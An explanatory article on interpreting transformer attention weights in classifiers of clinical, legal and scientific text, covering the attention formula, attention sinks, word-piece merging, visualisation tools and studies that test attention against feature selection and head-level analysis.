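# Interpreting attention weights in language models that classify domain text

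## What attention weights are and why people read them as explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document a label from a fixed list. Since about 2018, the usual classifier for specialised text, such as clinical notes, court rulings and research abstracts, has been a transformer. This type of neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and updates each list using the others in the document. Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each word contributes to each update. They are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over the text, so people who want to know why a classifier chose a label often look at them first.

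*Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* (Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical classifier of this kind. The team was collecting brain scans for research on Parkinson's disease and wanted to drop scans whose written reports mentioned other illnesses. Two radiologists labelled 2,038 reports of MRI head scans for abnormality and, separately, for small vessel disease. The team then adapted RadBERT, a transformer already trained on 4 million medical reports. On 408 reports held back for testing, balanced accuracy (a score that corrects for some labels being more common than others) reached 0.89 for abnormality and 0.93 for small vessel disease. These scores show that the classifier works, but they don't show which words in a report produced its label.

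### From document to label

Most classifiers of this kind derive from BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare medical term tends to break into several. BERT also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], at the end. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the base version) that encodes which token it is and its position in the text.

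The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "disease" also contains information from other tokens, which may include a "no" three words earlier or anything else in the report.

The [CLS] token doesn't correspond to any word, so its vector can serve as a summary of the document. The classifier takes this one vector from the last layer, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers with one row per label, and converts the results into probabilities.

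Training has two stages. In pretraining, BERT's developers hid 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the model to fill the gaps. Versions for particular fields are pretrained further on text from those fields. For BioBERT, which the systematic review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* covers, this text was biomedical articles from PubMed. In fine-tuning, developers supply labelled documents and adjust the network's parameters (110 million in BERT-base) until the right labels become probable. Only the output table starts from scratch. Devlin and colleagues note that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning matters a good deal for how label information gets from the words into [CLS].

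### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the form of attention that BERT uses:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The model computes them by multiplying the tokens' vectors by three learned matrices, so each token has a query, a key and a value. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as the information a position is looking for, the key as the information it offers, and the value as the content it passes on. These descriptions are metaphors for three lists of numbers, but they explain the three roles well enough.

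To update one token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token in the text, including its own. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector (64 in BERT-base), so that sums don't grow just because the vectors are long. The result is the attention score for that pair of tokens. The softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the products.

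Each row of the matrix A represents a token that receives information, and each column represents a token that supplies it, so the [CLS] row shows how much each token supplies to [CLS] in that step. The weights in each row must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and much of this weight often goes to attention sinks, which are tokens such as [SEP] that receive a lot of attention whatever the document is about.

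A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices and so its own A. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because they thought a single one would average together different kinds of relation between words.

### One weight per word, or 36 million

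The habit of reading attention as explanation is older than BERT. It grew up around recurrent classifiers, which process a text word by word and keep a running "hidden state" at each position. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard design, in which one attention layer sits between the hidden states and the output:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

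Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at word t, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, and $\theta$ and $\sigma$ turn the weighted average into a probability for the label. One of their tasks was to recognise from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient's record had a diabetes code. The summaries averaged 1,858 tokens, and for a summary of that length the classifier computes 1,858 attention weights, which sum to one and are used directly in the decision. Shading each word by its weight displays all of them without summarising them first.

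Hierarchical attention networks apply attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) recommended this design, arguing that visualizing the weights gives insight into how the classifier decides, while other methods are black boxes. *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes* (2022) applied the design to court cases.

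Even in this simple setting, attention weights apply to hidden states rather than directly to words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that these hidden states may already contain information from other words. When "disease" gets a large weight, the hidden state at that position may also contain information from the "no" before it.

Transformers make this much worse because the mixing happens again in every layer, and they also produce many more weights. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices per document. For a 500-token report, each matrix has 500 × 500 = 250,000 entries, for a total of 36 million weights. BERT-large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 96 million for the same report.

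Most of these weights do not directly affect the label. The classifier's output table uses only the final [CLS] vector, so in the last layer only the [CLS] row of each head can affect the prediction. That is 12 rows of 500 weights, or 6,000 of the layer's 3 million. Reading only those 6,000 would miss the weights in the previous 11 layers, which have already mixed information from other tokens into each token's vector.

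Restoring the old display, with one shade per word, therefore requires choosing a layer, choosing or averaging the heads, picking a row, and merging word pieces into words. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade patients' fitness for surgery from their notes, averaged the final layer's attention over its heads, and ranked phrases by the result. This is a reasonable choice, but several other reasonable choices could rank the phrases differently.

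### From a heavy weight to a reason

All such displays rest on the inference that if a word receives much attention, it is a reason for the label. Jain and Wallace describe this as the assumption that highly attended words "are responsible for model outputs". Their example is a hostile film review in which a recurrent classifier puts a large weight on "waste". A reader who sees the heat map naturally concludes that "waste" made the classifier label the review negative.

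People read attention weights as explanations partly because of the word "attention" itself. The weights in a row are also positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of credit. Reading them requires no extra computation, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. Vaswani and colleagues encouraged this reading from the start, remarking that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Bastings and Filippova suspect a more mundane reason, which is that attention happens to supply one number per input, so people understand it as a statement about those inputs.

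Jain and Wallace disputed the inference in 2019, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputed their tests, but the practice has continued. The 2026 review *Clinical AI in Radiology* still lists attention displays as a common approach for language models in radiology, but states that their validity "is not fully established".

Judging the inference requires the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) emphasize in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper describes an invented system to show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. The system's heat map highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks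 when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that highlight words, so they accept the right predictions, reject the wrong ones and do better at their task. In the terms of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the maps have utility, meaning that they help users reach a goal, but no faithfulness, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the prediction.

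Real explanations cause a less obvious form of the same problem. Courtman and colleagues explained their radiology classifier with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words by estimating how much each one contributes. "No" was among the most informative words for normal reports, which they took as evidence that the model is sensitive to negation. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) applied a related method, LIME, to a model that predicts length of hospital stay from discharge summaries. "No" was again among the most frequently selected words, but they classed it as an uninformative function word. Each interpretation may be right for its own task, but both are judgements of plausibility, based on what a sensible model ought to use, and a model may use something else.

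Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think it unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

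### Encoders then, prompted models now

Most of the evidence on attention in domain text concerns fine-tuned encoders like BERT. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, place these in a "fine-tuning paradigm" of models with up to about a billion parameters, and contrast them with much larger models that people steer with prompts.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) calls BERT-based encoders the default for medical text tasks, and they can still be more accurate. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* reports one test on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. A combination of five fine-tuned models reached an F1 score (which balances missed codes against false ones) of 70%, while GPT-5 scored 11% from instructions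 alone. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 all reached about 58%. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so that gap may not have lasted.

A prompted model has no [CLS] token and no output table for the task; it writes the label as the next words of a text. It does have attention weights, though each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and someone using a commercial model over the internet normally gets back text without the weights. The user can still ask for a written explanation. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a trained model and a prompted system to predict which statutes apply to a legal case. The trained model computes attention weights over the sentences of the case description, separately for each statute, and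 the paper presents the heavily weighted sentences as those "most responsible" for the prediction. Because the model encodes each sentence separately, each weight applies to a single sentence, whereas BERT's word-level weights can't be tied to single words in this way. The prompted system uses GPT-4o mini or the open model Mistral-7B to decide whether a statute applies and to explain why in prose.

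Sun describes the same shift across the field, from highlighted words to free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The old problem remains, because a fluent chain of reasoning can be a justification composed after the fact. Sun found that training a model to improve on one measure of a chain's faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others.

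## How a word-level attention matrix is built and drawn

A word-level attention matrix has one row and one column per word, and each cell gives the weight that the row's word puts on the column's word. Transformers compute weights between tokens, so researchers have to build the word-level matrix from those. They extract the token-level weights, choose layers and heads, often average the heads, remove special tokens such as [SEP], and merge word pieces into words. Each step discards information, and some of the choices determine which word ends up with the largest weight.

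### Getting the weights out of the model

The simplest attention code computes the whole matrix and holds it in memory, where a program can copy it. Long texts require a lot of memory, because the number of weights grows with the square of the length. BERT-base produces 36 million attention weights for a 500-token report, which take up 144 megabytes at four bytes each. A single head's matrix for a 100,000-token prompt would take up 40 gigabytes.

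Faster attention code avoids storing the full matrix. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which *GatedFWA* (2025) calls the default in current language-model software. *LazyFlash* (2026) explains that FlashAttention works through the matrix in small blocks and keeps running totals for the softmax, so it never writes the full matrix to the GPU's main memory. The model's output is the same, but there is no stored matrix to plot.

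*Attention backends*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's Transformers library, lists several interchangeable attention implementations, including the fast default, SDPA. *Exploring BERT Attention*, a course notebook, shows the library's warning that SDPA can't return attention weights. From version 5 of the library, users have to request the slower "eager" implementation by name to get the weights, which is a minor inconvenience for a BERT-sized classifier.

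With large models and long texts, people have to be more selective. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) needed only one number per token, the total attention that token receives, but still had to modify FlashAttention to get it. The softmax divides each weight by a total over its whole row, so the code has to finish the rows before it can add up the columns. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which uses attention in a safety filter for robots, leaves the fast code running, saves the inputs to the attention layers, and recomputes only the part of one head's map that it needs.

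All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally don't have.

Even a full set of weights leaves out the attention scores and the value vectors that the weights multiply. For example, scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

### Choosing layers and averaging heads

The notebook runs a small version of BERT on "The movie was surprisingly good, I really enjoyed it!" The nine words become 13 tokens when punctuation and special tokens are included. The model has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 matrices containing 8,112 weights in total. Each matrix is 13 by 13, so a plot of one matrix shows 169 of those weights.

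For a classifier, the obvious choice is the [CLS] row in the last layer, because the label comes from the final [CLS] vector. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives some support for looking at late layers. It compared BERT's attention before and after fine-tuning on seven general language tasks, and in all but one the last two layers changed most. But the last layer's [CLS] row can be very diffuse. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT, without fine-tuning, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, about as spread out as an even split among 49 tokens.

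Heads also differ widely. Clark and colleagues found four that put more than half their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. Other heads spread their attention so widely that no word typically got more than 10%. A few matched grammar well. For a direct object, one head put its largest weight on the right verb 87% of the time.

Averaging over heads can give a word a low rank even when one head weights it heavily. Suppose one head out of 12 puts 0.90 on "no" and the other 11 put 0.02 on it, for an average of 0.093. If all 12 heads put 0.10 on "seen", then "seen" outranks "no". Taking the maximum over heads would reverse the order, but the rows would no longer sum to one.

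The average also includes many heads whose patterns have little to do with the text's content. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five visual patterns, then trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Most of the regular patterns reflected attention to neighbouring tokens, special tokens, or both. They estimated that at most 32% to 61% of heads, depending on the task, could capture anything more informative.

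### Special tokens and attention sinks

Much of the weight in these averages goes to tokens that aren't words. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Their passages usually contained two [SEP] tokens, which together would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly across all tokens.

In a heatmap, a sink like this appears as a vertical stripe because many rows have their largest weight in the same column. The stripe also stretches the colour scale. If [SEP] gets 0.60 in every row, a word with 0.03 is hard to tell from a word with 0.01, even though it has three times the weight.

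Kovaleva and colleagues expected some stripes to mark meaningful words, so they checked nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations, but almost all the stripes came from [CLS] and [SEP]. Fine-tuning on a question-answering task increased some heads' attention to negation words, but those weights were still negligible compared with the special tokens'. In the final [CLS] row, [SEP] received the most attention in four of the seven tasks, and punctuation did in the other three. None of these tasks used domain text, but in a radiology report, [SEP] would probably also receive more attention in that row than "no".

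Clark and colleagues suggested that heads put so much weight on the separator token [SEP] because it serves as a "no-op" (short for "no operation") when a head's function doesn't apply to the current token. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs puts most of its weight on [SEP] when the current token isn't a noun. They also found that, from layer 5 onward, small changes to the weights on [SEP] would have very little effect on BERT's error in predicting hidden words. They doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because it put over 90% of its own attention on itself and the other [SEP], and so gathered little from the words.

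Current language models usually have their sink at the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Tokens in these models can't draw on later ones, so only the first token is available to every row.

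Su and colleagues first discuss the explanation that softmax requires each row to sum to one. Barbero and colleagues add that resting heads are useful because they limit how much information each layer mixes between tokens. Too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the special first token. They also examined a head that puts its weight on an apostrophe when one comes just before the current token, and on the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector was the smallest, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small value vectors for first tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that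 softmax models need sinks for tasks in which they must act only when a trigger appears.

The no-op explanation predicts that sinks should shrink if heads have another way to do nothing, and this is what happened when Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention step:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here Y is a head's output, X contains the tokens' current vectors, W is a learned matrix, and σ produces gate values between 0 and 1 that multiply the output entry by entry. When the gate values are near zero, the head contributes almost nothing. With gating, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%.

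Some recent models include such changes. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses gates, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention, and LongCat-Flash's developers penalised sinks during training. Removing the first token from a trained model is riskier, because it can substantially damage models that learned to rely on that token (*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026).

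Heatmaps of gated models should have fainter stripes, but they aren't necessarily easier to interpret. The attention matrix doesn't include the gate, so a word can have a weight of 0.40 in a head that contributes almost nothing because its gate is almost closed. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the sink at least indicates that the head is probably contributing little.

People who plot BERT's attention often delete the [CLS] and [SEP] columns and rescale what remains, which hides how much weight those tokens received. If one head gives [SEP] 0.90, "no" 0.06 and "nodules" 0.04, and another gives [SEP] nothing, "no" 0.60 and "nodules" 0.40, both rows read 0.60 and 0.40 after deletion and rescaling. Leaving the rows unscaled, or printing the deleted share beside each row, would show the difference. Deletion also misses sinks that aren't special tokens. BERT's deepest layers put a lot of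 weight on full stops and commas, and in newer models sinks can form on full stops and line breaks.

### Merging word pieces

When BERT's tokenizer splits a word, it marks each piece after the first with "##". Suppose that it splits "nodules" into "nod" and "##ules", and that in the phrase "no nodules seen" a row gives "no" 0.30, "nod" 0.20, "##ules" 0.20 and "seen" 0.30. There are several ways to turn this into a row of words:

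| Rule | no | nodules | seen | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the pieces | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average the pieces | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average, then rescale the row | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Keep only the first piece | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Summing puts "nodules" first, and averaging puts it last. The model and its weights are identical in both cases.

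When a word is split into pieces, Clark and colleagues sum the attention the pieces receive (the columns) and average the attention they give (the rows). In the example, "nodules" would receive 0.40. If "nod" gave 0.60 to "no" and "##ules" gave it nothing, the merged row would show 0.30 for "no". This method keeps every row's total at one. Their released code, *attention analysis*, can output word-level matrices directly. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) instead uses the first piece to represent the whole word. That is simple, but if "nod" had received 0.05 and "##ules" 0.35, most of the word's weight would be lost.

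For columns, summing is better justified than averaging, because a head's output adds up the contributions of all the pieces. But summing inflates the weight of words with many pieces. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, a four-piece term gets 0.40 while a single-piece word gets 0.10. Averaging corrects this but can understate the weight of a word with many pieces. If a head puts 0.40 on the one distinctive piece of a four-piece term and nothing on the rest, the average is 0.10. Both rules also hide which piece received the weight.

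Relatively few words in ordinary English are split into pieces. Clark and colleagues report about 8% in their data. More words are split in specialised text because a general vocabulary has fewer of its terms, and the missing terms are often the ones that matter for the label. The rule for combining the pieces' weights can move the name of a disease or a drug from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while unsplit words such as "no" and "seen" keep the same weight unless the rule rescales the row. The tokenizer can also create apparent differences between models. A model with a medical vocabulary might keep "nodules" whole, and then its matrix would differ from a general model's for reasons unrelated to what either learned about nodules.

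[CLS] is a single token, so a reader who needs only its row has no rows to average. The columns for a word split into several tokens must still be combined, and a ranking of words means little unless the paper states the rule used to combine them.

### Drawing the matrix

Attention heatmaps started in machine translation, according to *AttViz* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2020). A matrix of output words against input words suits translation well because it shows roughly which words correspond. For classifiers, people more often shade the words of the document. This works for documents of almost any length, but it shows only one number per word, so it requires all of the choices above.

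A full heatmap keeps every pair of words, but it quickly runs out of space as the text gets longer. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, a 500-token matrix leaves four pixels per column, too narrow for a legible label. *Exploring BERT Attention* draws a grid with one heatmap per head, four to a row, and a slider for the layer. Its 13-token sentence fits, but a 500-token report would get at most one pixel per column on the same screen.

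Grids also make it easy to name heads at a glance. The notebook labels three last-layer heads "Sentiment Phrase Heads" based on this one sentence. The model had not yet been trained on sentiment, and one of the three heads puts nearly all its weight on "was".

BertViz, which Vig introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), draws attention weights as lines between tokens. Its head view prints the text twice, side by side, with darker lines for higher weights. The model view puts a small diagram for every head in every layer on one page, 144 of them for BERT-base. A third view shows how the entries of the query and key vectors combine to produce a weight, but it works only with the versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa included in the tool.

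A 500-token report would need 250,000 lines per head. Selecting one token cuts this to 500, though many would lead to words off the screen. The *BertViz* documentation says the tool is for shorter inputs and warns that long ones can make it slow or crash an online session. It suggests displaying fewer layers, which helps with speed but again requires choosing which layers to show.

To keep long documents manageable, AttViz shows only the diagonal of each matrix, which is each token's attention to itself. It prints the text above one row of coloured cells per head, and can plot the mean, maximum, minimum, spread or entropy across heads as a line along the text. The display therefore grows in proportion to the document's length rather than its square. Škrlj and colleagues still cut their BBC news articles into short segments to make them easier to inspect.

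For a 500-token text, the diagonal contains only 500 of each head's 250,000 weights, or 0.2%. It omits everything that [CLS] draws from the words, and in the last layer of a BERT classifier a word's attention to itself can't affect the label. When the tool highlights "trillion" in a business story, that is weak evidence that the word mattered, though it may well have. *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) added charts that pool a token's self-attention over a whole dataset. These charts avoid the problem of long documents, but they don't show individual documents.

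*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) is the only one of these tools that follows attention back from the label through all the layers. It places [CLS] at the centre, surrounded by a ring of every token to which [CLS] gives a weight above a chosen threshold in any last-layer head. It then repeats the search for each of those tokens in the layer before, and so on outward. Twelve small marks beside each token represent the heads. Attention rollout traces a similar route numerically by multiplying the layers' matrices.

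The threshold makes the display readable but discards every weight below it, even if hundreds of small weights add up to most of a row. The summary above the sentence counts heads rather than adding weights, halves the counts with each layer further back, and caps every token at five circles, partly because punctuation would otherwise score very highly. DeRose and colleagues tested the design on pairs of sentences, where each ring had at most five to ten more tokens than the one inside it. At ten more per layer, the outer ring holds about 110 tokens. The threshold is hard to set for long reports, because an even split over 500 tokens gives each a weight of only 0.002. A threshold that works for a sentence pair might leave little except the sinks, and a much lower one would fill the rings with most of the document.

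## What inspection found in scientific, medical and legal text

Most studies of attention in domain text rely on inspection. Researchers train a classifier, extract its attention weights and look at which words received the most weight, without changing the model or the text. These words are often sensible, but they can just reflect the vocabulary of the documents, so the same method can work on one collection and fail on another.

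### Research abstracts from 22 fields

In *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021) trained BERT and several related models on the titles and abstracts of 187,000 papers from 2011. Each paper had one or more of 22 labels, such as economics, law or computer science. SciBERT, a version pretrained on scientific papers, reached an F-measure of 0.838, compared with 0.819 for BERT. A linear classifier that works from individual words reached 0.807, so most of this task is recognising vocabulary.

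They analysed attention in up to 500 papers per field. For each paper they averaged the 12 heads of the last layer, merged word pieces by averaging their weights, and then averaged each column of the attention matrix, which gives the mean weight a word receives from all the tokens in the text. They kept the words whose column average was above the average for the whole matrix. This left 8,840 words for BERT (16% of the vocabulary), 12,265 for SciBERT (22%) and 17,773 for BioBERT (32%). They took this as a hint that attention performs a kind of feature selection, the older practice of choosing a subset of words before training a classifier.

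These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because attention weights are very uneven, and in an uneven set only a minority of values usually lies above the mean.

The attended words are more persuasive. The words BERT attends to most often in biology include "species", "gene", "cell" and "protein". In computer science they include "data", "image" and "network", and in history and archaeology "history", "historical" and "archaeological", but also "precipitation". Commas and full stops rank near the top in all three fields. BioBERT's biology list starts with "of", "the", "in", a full stop and "to", and "species" comes sixth.

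A more basic problem with the column averages is that only the last layer's [CLS] row can affect the label. For an abstract of 200 tokens, that row supplies just one of the 200 values in each column average. A list based on the [CLS] row alone could be quite different.

### Attended words against standard feature selection

Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez compared the attended words with the choices of four standard methods. Document frequency counts how many documents contain a word and ignores the labels. Chi-square measures how far a word and a label are from being independent. Information gain measures how much a word's presence or absence reduces uncertainty about the label. Categorical proportional difference measures how well a word sets one category apart from the others. After removing stop words (very common words such as "the"), they took equally long lists from each method and counted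 the words in common:

| Model | Share of vocabulary attended | Document frequency | Information gain | Chi-square | Proportional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16% | 60% | 54% | 43% | 12% |
| SciBERT | 22% | 58% | 49% | 42% | 20% |
| BioBERT | 32% | 64% | 55% | 44% | 25% |

Two random lists that each cover 16% of a vocabulary would share about 16% of their words, so the first column of numbers also shows roughly how much overlap to expect by chance. The overlap with proportional difference is slightly below that level for all three models. The largest overlap is with document frequency, the only method that uses no information about the fields.

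Word frequency may explain part of this. The description suggests that a word joins the attended list if it exceeds the average in a single paper, which would give common words many more chances to qualify. A word with a 5% chance of passing in any one paper has about a 10% chance overall if it occurs in two papers, and a 99% chance if it occurs in 100.

The word rankings seem somewhat more favorable to attention. For the top 1,000 words, BERT's and SciBERT's rankings were closer to information gain than to document frequency, while BioBERT's was closest to document frequency throughout. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez attribute BioBERT's result to its vocabulary, which comes from BERT and splits many scientific terms into pieces. But BERT splits them the same way, so the vocabulary alone can't explain why the two models differ.

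They also checked how many of each method's top 100 words per field are linked to that field in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. Across 17 fields, 169 of BERT's 1,700 words were linked, compared with 143 for SciBERT and 79 for BioBERT. Among the ordinary methods, document frequency had 139, and chi-square and information gain had 105 each. When the words were weighted by frequency, the three models rose to between 288 and 296. Chi-square reached 291 with TF-IDF, a standard weighting that favours words common in one document but rare in the rest. Attention's advantage over ordinary methods therefore depends a lot on how the words are weighted.

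Attention did produce stable lists. Across five samples of the data, the average overlap between a model's lists was 0.83 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for chi-square and 0.65 for information gain. Document frequency, a plain count, was just as stable at 0.86.

In the most informative test, Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez used the word lists to train new classifiers, including logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forests, a small neural network and a support vector machine. Classifiers trained on words selected by chi-square or information gain were generally more accurate than those trained on the most attended words. The researchers concluded that the most attended words are relevant to a field, but the information that separates the fields is in BERT's final vectors and output layer.

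This is good evidence against using attention to select features, but only indirect evidence about which words BERT used. A simple classifier relies on words that identify a field by themselves. BERT can treat "network" differently beside "neurons" than beside "router", so a word that is useless to the new classifier may still affect BERT's prediction.

### Radiology reports with a shared vocabulary

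In *On the Behaviour of BERT's Attention for the Classification of Medical Reports*, Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) tried the same analysis on Italian radiology reports and got nothing useful from it. They had 5,752 chest CT reports from a hospital in Brescia and used an Italian BERT that they had first trained further on 10,000 unlabelled reports. The model separated first exams from follow-ups with 96.1% accuracy and suspicious results from negative ones with 87.4%. For suspicious reports, it also judged whether the lesion was a tumour or of uncertain nature, with 73.6% accuracy.

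They suspect that the word lists failed because the reports mostly share one vocabulary. This is plausible, since a report that finds nodules and a report that rules them out both contain the word "nodules". The label depends on whether "no" comes before the word, or on what the report says about the nodules' edges. A list of single words can't show this, even if the classifier handles it well.

This remains a guess, because the study that reports the failure mentions it in one sentence, without word lists or overlap figures, and the two studies also differ in language, model and labels. A plain word count would be an easy check. If it gives much the same list for each label as attention does, the list probably reflects the documents more than the classifier. I expect word frequency also explains much of the result on the 22 fields, since "species" and "gene" would rank high in almost any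 count of words from biology abstracts.

### Sorting heads and linking words

Putelli and colleagues then turned to individual heads. Column averages discard which word attends to which, and a single head's matrix keeps that information. To avoid sorting 144 heads by eye, they compared each row of weights with a few reference patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are:

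$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Here P is a token's row of weights and Q is the reference pattern. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The first reference pattern puts all the weight on [SEP]. A token counts as "operative" if its row differs from this pattern by more than 0.5. By the formula, this happens when [SEP] gets less than about 29% of the token's weight, however the rest is spread. Heads in which at most half the tokens are operative form the "Mixed" group. For the other heads, the next reference pattern is an even spread over all tokens. The average divergence from this pattern is below 0.4 for "Broadcast" heads and above 0.7 for "Offset" heads, which mostly attend to the previous or next token.

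The heads in between fall into two groups. "Local" heads attend to other words in the same sentence, while "Not Local" heads attend to the token itself, to repeats of it, or to similar words. The paper separates the groups by measuring each head's divergence from a pattern that puts all the weight on the token itself, with a cutoff of 0.6. It labels heads below the cutoff "Local", which looks like a mistake, because a low divergence means that a token attends mostly to itself, as in "Not Local" heads.

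Broadcast heads dominated the first two layers, Local heads the middle layers and Mixed heads the last ones. This may be another reason the word lists failed, since an average over the last layer mostly covers heads whose tokens attend to [SEP]. Putelli and colleagues set the cutoffs by looking at their own reports, and 10 to 15 heads changed group from one report to another.

Putelli and colleagues looked for the strongest links within a head by applying a clustering method called Mean Shift to each token's weights. It treats the weights as points on a line and moves each point towards the average of its neighbours until the points gather in groups. Weights of 0.41, 0.38, 0.03 and 0.02, for example, might split into a high pair and a low pair. The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance, which helps because some heads concentrate on one word and others on several. They kept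 only the highest group and admit that the role of the middle groups is unclear.

They read through these links, guessed what a head was doing, and then annotated examples by hand to see how often the head made the expected link:

| Head (layer, number) | Link | Examples | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,10) | inferior → superior | 5,332 | 99.83% |
| (6,10) | left → right | 1,784 | 99.94% |
| (6,10) | lesions → nodule | 938 | 99.98% |
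| (6,10) | artery → aorta | 606 | 67.66% |
| (9,6) | local → recurrence | 118 | 98.30% |
| (9,6) | pulmonary → artery | 1,090 | 58.07% |
| (7,12) | lesions → "non" | over 800 | 86.0% |

The figure for "lesions" and "nodule" can't be right, because a single miss in 938 examples would lower it to 99.89%, but the link is clearly very regular. Head (6,10) links a word to its other occurrences if there are any, then to related words or opposites, and otherwise to itself. Head (9,6) links adjectives to nouns. Head (7,12) links a denied finding to the Italian "non", and head (9,8) links "non" to the denied finding with 67.9% accuracy.

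### What the head accuracies show

The best of these numbers are too consistent to be luck, so single heads can contain patterns that an average hides. The nature of those patterns is less clear, because Putelli and colleagues don't compare them with a simpler method. Adjectives usually follow their nouns in Italian, so a rule that always picks the previous word might also link "local" to "recurrence" most of the time. That rule wouldn't explain head (6,10), whose links can span a whole report. But "left" and "right" occur in very similar contexts, so BERT probably gives them similar vectors, and picking the most similar word in the report might do nearly as well as the head.

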